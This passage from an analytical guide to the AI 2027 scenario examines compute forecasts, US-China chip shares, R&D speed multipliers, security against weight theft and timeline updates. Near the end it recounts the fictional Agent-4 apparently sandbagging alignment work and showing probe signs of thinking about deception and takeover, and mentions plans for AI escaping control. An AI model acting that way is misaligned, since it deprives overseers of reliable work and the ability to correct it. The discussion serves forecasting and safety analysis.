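The amount of text that each copy keeps in memory also matters. The table's figure of 262,000 tokens comes from a workload that Epoch AI uses to compare chips, as described in the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The row keeps Dean's assumption about how much a model stores for each token. On Epoch AI's workload, Nvidia's GB300 does eight times as much as the older H200, although its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6 times, while its peak computing speed grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These capacities are calculated, and when Epoch AI checked one against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted output.

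RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a simpler version of this calculation. It estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute and concludes that it can run ten times as many AI workers. This conclusion holds only if both countries run their models at the same speed on chips with similar memory. If China has fewer of the newest chips, the gap in AI workers could be wider than the gap in compute measured in H100-equivalents (H100e).

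### Power and cost

Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will draw about 10 gigawatts, or 0.8 per cent of American generating capacity. All AI data centres together will draw about 60 gigawatts, 50 of them in the United States. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply to readers who thought the scenario underrated China, argues that the United States can probably find enough electricity to avoid a bottleneck in 2027 and 2028.

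Money is a tight constraint on the growth in computing power that AI 2027 assumes. The scenario has world spending on AI data centres rising from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The leading company's revenue would have to grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and its computing power would cost about $100 billion that year. If that revenue is doubtful, so is the company's assumed 20 per cent share of the world's AI computing power, since the revenue is meant to pay for it.

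### What the US-China ratio does in the story

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent. Despite this five-to-one ratio, China is only three to six months behind in the story, because the race is between projects, not whole countries. China gathers chips worth 10 per cent of the world's compute into its national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The American company therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

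A rough formula converts such ratios into lead times. The leading company's compute grows 3.4 times a year in the forecast, so a rival with a fraction 1/*R* of its compute, growing at the same rate, needs log *R* / log 3.4 years to reach the leader's present level. That is 4 months for *R* = 1.5, 7 months for *R* = 2, and 16 months for *R* = 5. The formula ignores algorithms, but it shows why the weaker side would want to centralise. China cuts a gap of more than a year to a few months by pooling chips it already has.

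Centralising computing power would help the United States too. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a national project could bring forward the growth of American training runs by about two years. AI 2027's race ending has no such project, which the AI Futures Project calls a conservative assumption, meaning that it favours China.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because it saves the time needed to train the model. A project with the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need about 290 days to train a model the size of Agent-2. But the thief still has to run the model on its own chips, and with half as many chips it can run only half as many AI researchers at the same speed. In AI 2027, the stolen model therefore brings China close to the United States but not ahead of it.

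The stronger side gains bargaining power, because it can offer chips or withhold them, and a longer lead gives it more time to negotiate before its rival catches up. This advantage may end when China makes large numbers of good chips, which the AI Futures Project expects in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. An agreement that depends on American control of the chip supply would therefore be easier to reach in 2027 than in 2035.

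### How the forecast compares with 2026

Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well. He expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a count of more than 15 million in January, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. Epoch AI calculates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth slowed to 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, which was still faster than Dean assumed. If the 20 million grew 2.5 times during 2026, the total would reach 50 million H100e by the end of the year, compared with his forecast of 40 million.

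His power figures look too low. He gave 15 gigawatts for all AI data centres in 2025. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's power figures cover only the chips, and it says a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, which would bring the total to more than 20 gigawatts.

Spending may also be ahead of the forecast. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, compared with about $102 billion for China's largest firms. Dean expected $600 billion worldwide, but for AI data centres only, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

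The largest data centres in each country give some idea of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, so Dean's leading company would need the equivalent of ten such sites by the end of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that a single system would not reach 9 gigawatts until 2030, at a cost of $200 billion.

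Nobody can make the same comparison for training runs, because the leading developers don't publish the FLOP used to train their closed 2026 models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and no reliable public estimate exists to compare with Agent-1 or Agent-2. Even for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, Epoch AI's data on American and Chinese models has no training compute figure. The growth in chips makes runs of the forecast size possible, but it doesn't show that any company has done one.

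### China's chips in 2026

Two sources appear to support the AI Futures Project's national shares, but they are close to being one piece of evidence because Epoch AI contributed to both. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the United States 75 per cent and China 15, and the Federal Reserve (2025) gives 74 and 14. In each case the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.

Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate where chips went. It found that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. Dean and his colleagues had assumed roughly constant national shares, but the American share has been rising. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same research, it was 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in 2022 to 2024, 72 per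 cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

China's share of the world's AI computing power depends heavily on whether smuggled chips are counted. The chips that Chinese companies openly own make up about 5 per cent of the world's stock, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100e altogether, or a tenth of the world's stock.

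Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the figure again. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access and gets about 2.8 million H100e. That is 14 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and close to Dean's figure, which also measures use rather than ownership.

Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, reached the same number by estimating how much work China's AI systems do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because his result depends heavily on the share of chips he assumes are in use. Corvino calculates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e, then assumes that only 20 per cent of its chips are working at any moment, which raises the total fivefold to about 2.8 million. Assuming 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 per cent 1.9 million.

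Dean was right that China would continue to rely on foreign chips. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027, with the largest channel being compute rented abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. China's own chip production has grown less than the forecast might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

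Enforcement can also change these numbers quickly. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Scenario writers should therefore try several levels of smuggling and renting instead of assuming that one level will hold for years.

### Where the figure of 16 comes from

80,000 Hours also states that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, much more than the shares above imply. Heffernan attributes the number to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute. The institute used it to ask how far ahead American models should be. The number therefore appears to have started as an estimate of computing power for training models and later been repeated as an estimate covering all AI chips.

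| American compute as a multiple of China's | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Advanced chips, 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| 7 | Compute supplied since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| 10 | Total compute capacity, 2025 | RAND |
| 16 | Training compute, 2026 | Institute for Progress, cited by Heffernan |

These estimates can all be roughly right because they measure different things. Total capacity is the better guide to how many AI workers a country could run, while training compute is the better guide to who leads in building models, though other factors also affect that lead. The institute calculated that a ratio of 16 would put China about 13 months behind, but Chinese models trail by about six and a half months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation closes about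 half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is only slightly more than the three to six months in the story, but China got there without pooling its chips, which Dean expected it to start doing in 2026. In late 2026 several technology giants and start-ups were still competing for chips, and the start-ups had very few. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. The forecast's totals have therefore been more accurate than its assumption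 about centralisation, on which the story's close race depends. If China did pool its chips while still learning from American models, it could come closer than it does in the story.

### Later versions of the forecast

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, uses a lowered version of the AI Futures Project's compute forecast. The 2025 forecast, extended to 2030, gave 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide. *Europe 2031* has about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. Annual growth falls from around 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Europe 2031* checks this against an estimate that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts.

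Measuring in gigawatts suits a scenario for European officials, who have to plan power grids. But it overstates China's computing capacity, because China's chips need more electricity for the same work. China has about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but, excluding smuggled chips, only about 5 per cent measured in H100 equivalents.

The national shares also changed between versions. One draft of *Europe 2031* reports that the AI Futures Project now puts 87 per cent of the world's compute in the United States and 11 per cent in China in 2026, shifting to 84 and nearly 16 per cent by the end of the decade, which leaves almost nothing for other countries. The published version still gives China 15 per cent in 2031, but it lowers the American share to just under 70 per cent and gives Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, after counting announced projects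 in places such as the United Arab Emirates and India.

According to another draft, the figures came from an update that the AI Futures Project planned to publish with a scenario called *AI 2030*. The scenario that appeared was *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and four others, with a supplement called *Compute in Plan A*. In *AI 2027* more chips bring superintelligence sooner, whereas in *AI 2040* the world's stock of compute keeps growing but an agreement restricts how people may use it.

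The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder", because if the agreement broke down, its members could quickly use all those chips for the research it had held back. Larsen accepts that a version of the plan could limit the chips themselves, and thinks such a limit would be easier to enforce. The size of the danger depends on how fast computing capacity grows. On *Europe 2031*'s path, an agreement that collapsed in 2031 would leave its members with about 12 times the capacity the world had at the start of 2026.

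## Setting the speed of progress and the size of the lead

Chips lead to better AI only through research, and in *AI 2027* AI systems do a growing share of that research. Each improvement speeds up the next, so a lead of a few months can mean a very large difference in capability. A scenario writer therefore has to decide how much AI speeds up research and how far ahead the leader is.

### Milestones and multipliers

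*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the route from automated coding to superintelligence into four milestones and gives each an R&D progress multiplier. The multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks using only AI from 2024 or earlier. The comparison assumes no large increase in compute, so the multiplier covers progress from better algorithms and data but not from bigger training runs.

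| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Unaided human work to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
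| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any human | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

For each of the first two milestones, the company must also be able to use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. For the third, the AI's lead over the best researcher, measured in doublings, must be twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. If the best researcher is worth four median ones (two doublings), the AI must be worth 16 of the best (four doublings).

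The multipliers turn years of human work into months. Suppose a step would take *H* years unaided, and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂ at a steady percentage rate as the work proceeds. The calendar time is then

*H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

Under the formula, the 19 years from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher shrink to 0.3 years, and the next 95 years shrink to 0.16. Both results match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. For the first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, the formula gives 0.4 years and the simulation 0.3, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

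Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent intervals are extremely wide, running from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. If superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, and the interval extends beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

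### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose North is three months ahead of South, and both work at a multiplier of 5. South needs three months to reach North's present level, and would need 15 months if unaided. At a multiplier of 25, three months of work equals more than six years of unaided progress. The lead is still three months, but the difference in capability is far greater. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, a project three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027 would have the AI researchers that OpenBrain had in August, and OpenBrain would be doing research ten times as fast as that project.

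If North stops improving its AI for a month to work on safety while South continues, its three-month lead falls to two months. After three months of this, the lead is gone. If AI sped up safety research as much as other research, one month of safety work would be worth five without AI help. But safety work may speed up less, because it is often hard to check whether an AI is safe. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding before research partly because code is easier to check.

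Kokotajlo has informally polled about 100 people on these numbers by show of hands, roughly 40 per cent of them from leading AI companies. The typical answer was a three-month lead, with a third of it, or one month, given up for safety.

Such a poll proves very little. The people in the room weren't a random sample, they could see one another's hands, and a typical answer hides how much they disagreed. Those from AI companies may know how far ahead their employer is, but few of them would decide how to use the lead, and knowing its size doesn't show whether a leader would slow down. The poll is most useful for giving a scenario a starting value, which the writer should then vary.

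### Why extra researchers may not help much

AI researchers need compute for their experiments, and hiring a million more of them doesn't add any chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly accept this objection and build it into their first multiplier. They assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but people still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. To estimate the overall gain, they list what a company could do if code cost almost nothing:

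- Concentrate its chips on the most important project, because the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times).
- Find bugs in advance and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Accept some loss because copies of one AI share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

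Multiplied together, these come to about 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland got a speedup of 417 times from a similar list, rejected it as too high, and built up a lower figure from surveys. Researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut their progress per hour to 22 per cent of what it was, so the overall speedup is about 7 times instead of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5, and the lack of variety among copies roughly halves the result, giving a final speedup of 26 times.

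The 22 per cent comes from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60 per cent of their present speed, with a range from 20 to 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60 to 40 because leading companies' research needs more compute, then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of present compute. Starting from the lowest answer, 20, would have reduced the gain from 7 to about 3 and made the total about 10. A separate survey of five current or former AI company employees led them to a multiplier of 24, but that calculation uses the same factor of 2.5, so the two results aren't fully independent.

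The later multipliers depend on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher rather than its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans.

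Scott Alexander makes the same reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, arguing that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. This shows that algorithms matter, but companies found them while their stocks of chips were growing quickly, so it doesn't show how fast progress would be with a fixed stock. The reply supports a multiplier well above 1, but gives much less support to 250 or 2,000, which require skill far beyond any yet observed.

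In November 2026, METR, an independent research organisation, provided better evidence than these polls when it reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

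The gap between 12 and 1.9 is what we would expect if the compute objection is right. It isn't a clean test, because people may overrate their own productivity, and they had weaker models for much of that year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of its reasoning.

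### What shrinks a lead

A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's results. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) distinguishes the theft of weights from the theft of algorithmic secrets, which are recent discoveries about how to build better AI. He grades protection against each on RAND's scale from 1 to 5. A company at level 3 can withstand a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee with a budget of up to $1 million. Level 4 protects against a typical operation by a state-sponsored group, with up to $10 million and about 100 people. Level 5 protects against the most capable states' highest-priority operations, with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people. For weights, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months.

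Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for the security of their model weights in late 2024. He expected leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting fast internet connections out of their data centres. Level 3 would not stop a determined state, and in the story China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain improve its security, but moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year. Until the theft, China is about six months behind. The theft gives it a more capable model, which it can also use to speed up its own research.

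Dean also expects models to shrink after early 2027 as algorithms become more efficient. Smaller models are quicker to copy out of a data centre, which would offset some of the improvement in security. In the scenario, China steals a full set of weights only once, which may be too favourable to the United States.

Secrets are much easier to steal than models. Dean counts a theft as successful if the attacker gets 1 kilobyte, less than a page of text, of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's discoveries. A model is about 2 terabytes. He describes the difference as a factor of about a million, but his figures give 2 billion. Employees can memorise this much or take it to a new employer. Dean expects about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access to these secrets in 2026, and assumes that up to 1 per cent of them, or 20 people, are passing information to China.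 Even after OpenBrain limits access to about 100 employees, it doesn't reach level 5 security for its secrets until 2028. These figures are rough guesses, based partly on the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project and on anonymous polls at security workshops.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) still think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights too, if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future.

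Companies also give away part of their lead. Publishing a method saves rivals the experiments that led to it, and releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, saves them the training run as well. Dean expected Chinese companies to keep sharing their work until they reached the frontier, because a follower gains more from sharing than it loses. He also thought good open Chinese models made American companies less concerned about security in 2025. In a scenario with many rivals, the best open model limits the leader's advantage, because any developer with enough chips can start from it.

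### How far behind China is

Dean assumed a six-month gap, which is close to the later estimates of about six and a half months from the Institute for Progress and about seven months from Epoch AI. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's other competitors are three to nine months behind, so a leader that slows down for safety may have to worry about American rivals as much as Chinese ones.

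The measured gap is the time since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. China may need a different amount of time to match the best American models. Public comparisons also include only models that outsiders can test, and METR found that Anthropic had completed three models between July and October 2026 without releasing them. If an American company holds back its best model for four months and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a measured gap of seven months means a real gap of 11.

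The rivals may also progress at different speeds. If the leader has progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, seven months of its progress would take a rival still at the old rate about 13 months. A rival with equally good AI researchers would need only seven, which is another reason stealing a model is so valuable. Scenario writers should therefore state the lead in calendar time and give each side's multiplier separately.

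### The dispute over the timelines model

The dates in AI 2027 depend on when superhuman coders arrive. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates this partly from time horizons, which METR measures. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. If the horizon keeps doubling, AI should eventually be able to do all the coding a company needs.

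In June 2025 a writer known as titotal published a long critique of this model, arguing that one of its assumptions had little evidence behind it and largely determined the result. The assumption was that growth might be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The starting horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast. Twenty doublings take about 40 months and thirty take about 43, so an AI that began with a horizon a thousand times shorter would reach the same level less than four months later. With ordinary exponential growth, the extra ten doublings would take 45 months.

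titotal also questioned how much the model let AI speed up research before coding was fully automated, and found that a widely shared graph did not match the model. The team later confirmed that the graph contained an error.

Lifland replied that the criticisms did not overturn the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first he didn't expect the criticisms to change the team's median much, but later added that the resulting changes might move it significantly. He also apologised for revising the model without announcing it. An earlier revision, in May 2025, had already lengthened his timelines somewhat in response to other feedback.

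The largest change came in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. titotal had rightly pressed the group on this issue.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They add that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend in time horizons is, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. This avoids choosing a horizon but requires a reliable estimate of uplift, which is also hard to get.

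### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compare its quantitative predictions with events. They give each prediction a ratio of actual to predicted pace, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall ratio at about 0.65, and in July they raised it to about 0.75 after a preliminary look at newer data.

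Some predictions were much more accurate than others. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.

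Applying the overall ratio stretches the story's calendar. The story was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those periods become 32 months and about 50 months. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, although the story's central claim is that progress accelerates.

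Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the ratios. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 and a median of 84. They have published the spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation. The speed-up that AI gives to research, which is the measure that matters most for leads, fell much further short of the prediction than the overall figure. One critic pointed out that, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, it was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The pair attribute the shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up in early 2025.

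### Forecasts up to November 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, brought forward forecasts that had moved back in late 2025. Its milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and both men shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The August update made only slight changes.

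In November they made a much larger change, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent. The 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from more compute, so it isn't directly comparable with the multipliers in the 2025 forecast. If half of normal progress comes from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as normal to produce the overall figure of 1.7. That is less than half the multiplier of 5 that they gave the superhuman coder.

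The November update's unanimous forecast is now that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially and deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The definition of the milestone has changed since 2025 and is now roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

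| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

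These dates are closer together than the evidence justifies, because the methods share much of their data, a lot of it from one company. The February date also uses only the runs in which the model happened to produce the observed acceleration, and in Kokotajlo's version those were fewer than 4 in 100. A model that so rarely reproduces what happened may have the wrong structure, in which case those runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and that the modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that these undermine the main conclusions.

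In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws similar conclusions from METR's report. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly double the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

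The strongest evidence for a slower pace comes from companies other than Anthropic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of tasks completed with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published any of the same quality. It is therefore unclear from the public evidence whether Anthropic is ahead of the others or its benchmark scores overstate its progress.

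The forecast is for unrestricted progress, so it won't be disproved if companies or governments slow development and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027. Its authors are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people have overreacted and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He advises against any plan that needs time beyond 2027, and equally against any plan that fails if the decisive events come later.

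## Deciding how rivals behave and where the story branches

Once a scenario writer has settled the chip supply, the speed of research and the size of the lead, they still have to decide how people will act. Leaders with the same chips and the same evidence can race, bargain or attack, and no compute forecast can determine which they will choose. *AI 2027* tells a single story until October 2027, then branches when a committee of ten votes on whether to keep using an AI it has reason to distrust. The politics behind that vote begin in China more than a year earlier.

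### From centralised chips to a committee vote

In AI 2027, China's leader overcomes his suspicion of software companies in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise AI research. The companies share only ideas at first, but by the end of the year they are exchanging model weights and dividing work among their data centres. The government builds a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips. By February 2027 the zone holds 40 per cent of China's AI compute. China centralises because it is short of chips, but centralising also makes the chips easier to defend. When the United States launches cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2, the zone has already cut its outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

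The White House grasps what is happening in August 2027, when OpenBrain's AI multiplies the speed of its research by 25 and DeepCent's by only 10. Officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They prepare several plans:

- Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, the government could take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, against DeepCent's 10.
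- The Pentagon draws up a plan for attacks on Chinese data centres, as a last resort.
- Diplomats consider an arms control treaty. Large data centres are hard to hide and nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but officials would rather extend the American lead.
- A small group plans for an AI that escapes human control, and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system.

China's leaders discuss stealing another model and moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. They also approach American diplomats about a treaty setting limits, because China is behind and expects the gap to grow. The approach fails because the United States sees little reason to accept limits while it is ahead.

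Agent-4, the AI that the committee will vote on, arrives in September. The older Agent-3 tests it and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks. Noise should make the work worse, so Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing it badly. Probes, which are detectors trained to recognise patterns inside a model, also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. Researchers have also built misaligned models on purpose and found that their methods can't reliably detect or correct the misalignment.

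None of this is proof, because the probes often raise false alarms and the experiments with misaligned models show only that OpenBrain could miss a dangerous AI. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise that adds safety training and monitoring but barely slows the work.

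The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race branch and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown branch, so changing two votes changes the ending. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race branch.

The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model show how people with the same evidence could vote differently. A safe American win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe Chinese win 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Suppose a committee member thinks Agent-4 is misaligned with probability *q*, and that slowing down would hand China the win with probability *r*. Continuing has an expected value of 1 − *q* if it guarantees an American win. Slowing down has an expected value of 1 − *re* if it removes the danger at home and China's AI is safe. The member should therefore vote to slow down if *q* is greater than *re*.

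With *r* at 0.5, a member with an enmity of 0.8 must put the danger above 40 per cent before voting to slow down, compared with 20 per cent for a member with an enmity of 0.4. If both put the danger at 30 per cent, only the second votes to slow down.

The result changes if China's AI also has a 0.5 chance of being misaligned. Slowing down is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 to the less hostile member, whose threshold rises from 20 to 35 per cent, so that member now votes to continue as well. The risk of a misaligned rival AI therefore weakens the case for slowing down alone and strengthens the case for a joint slowdown.

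### Two endings with the same kind of treaty

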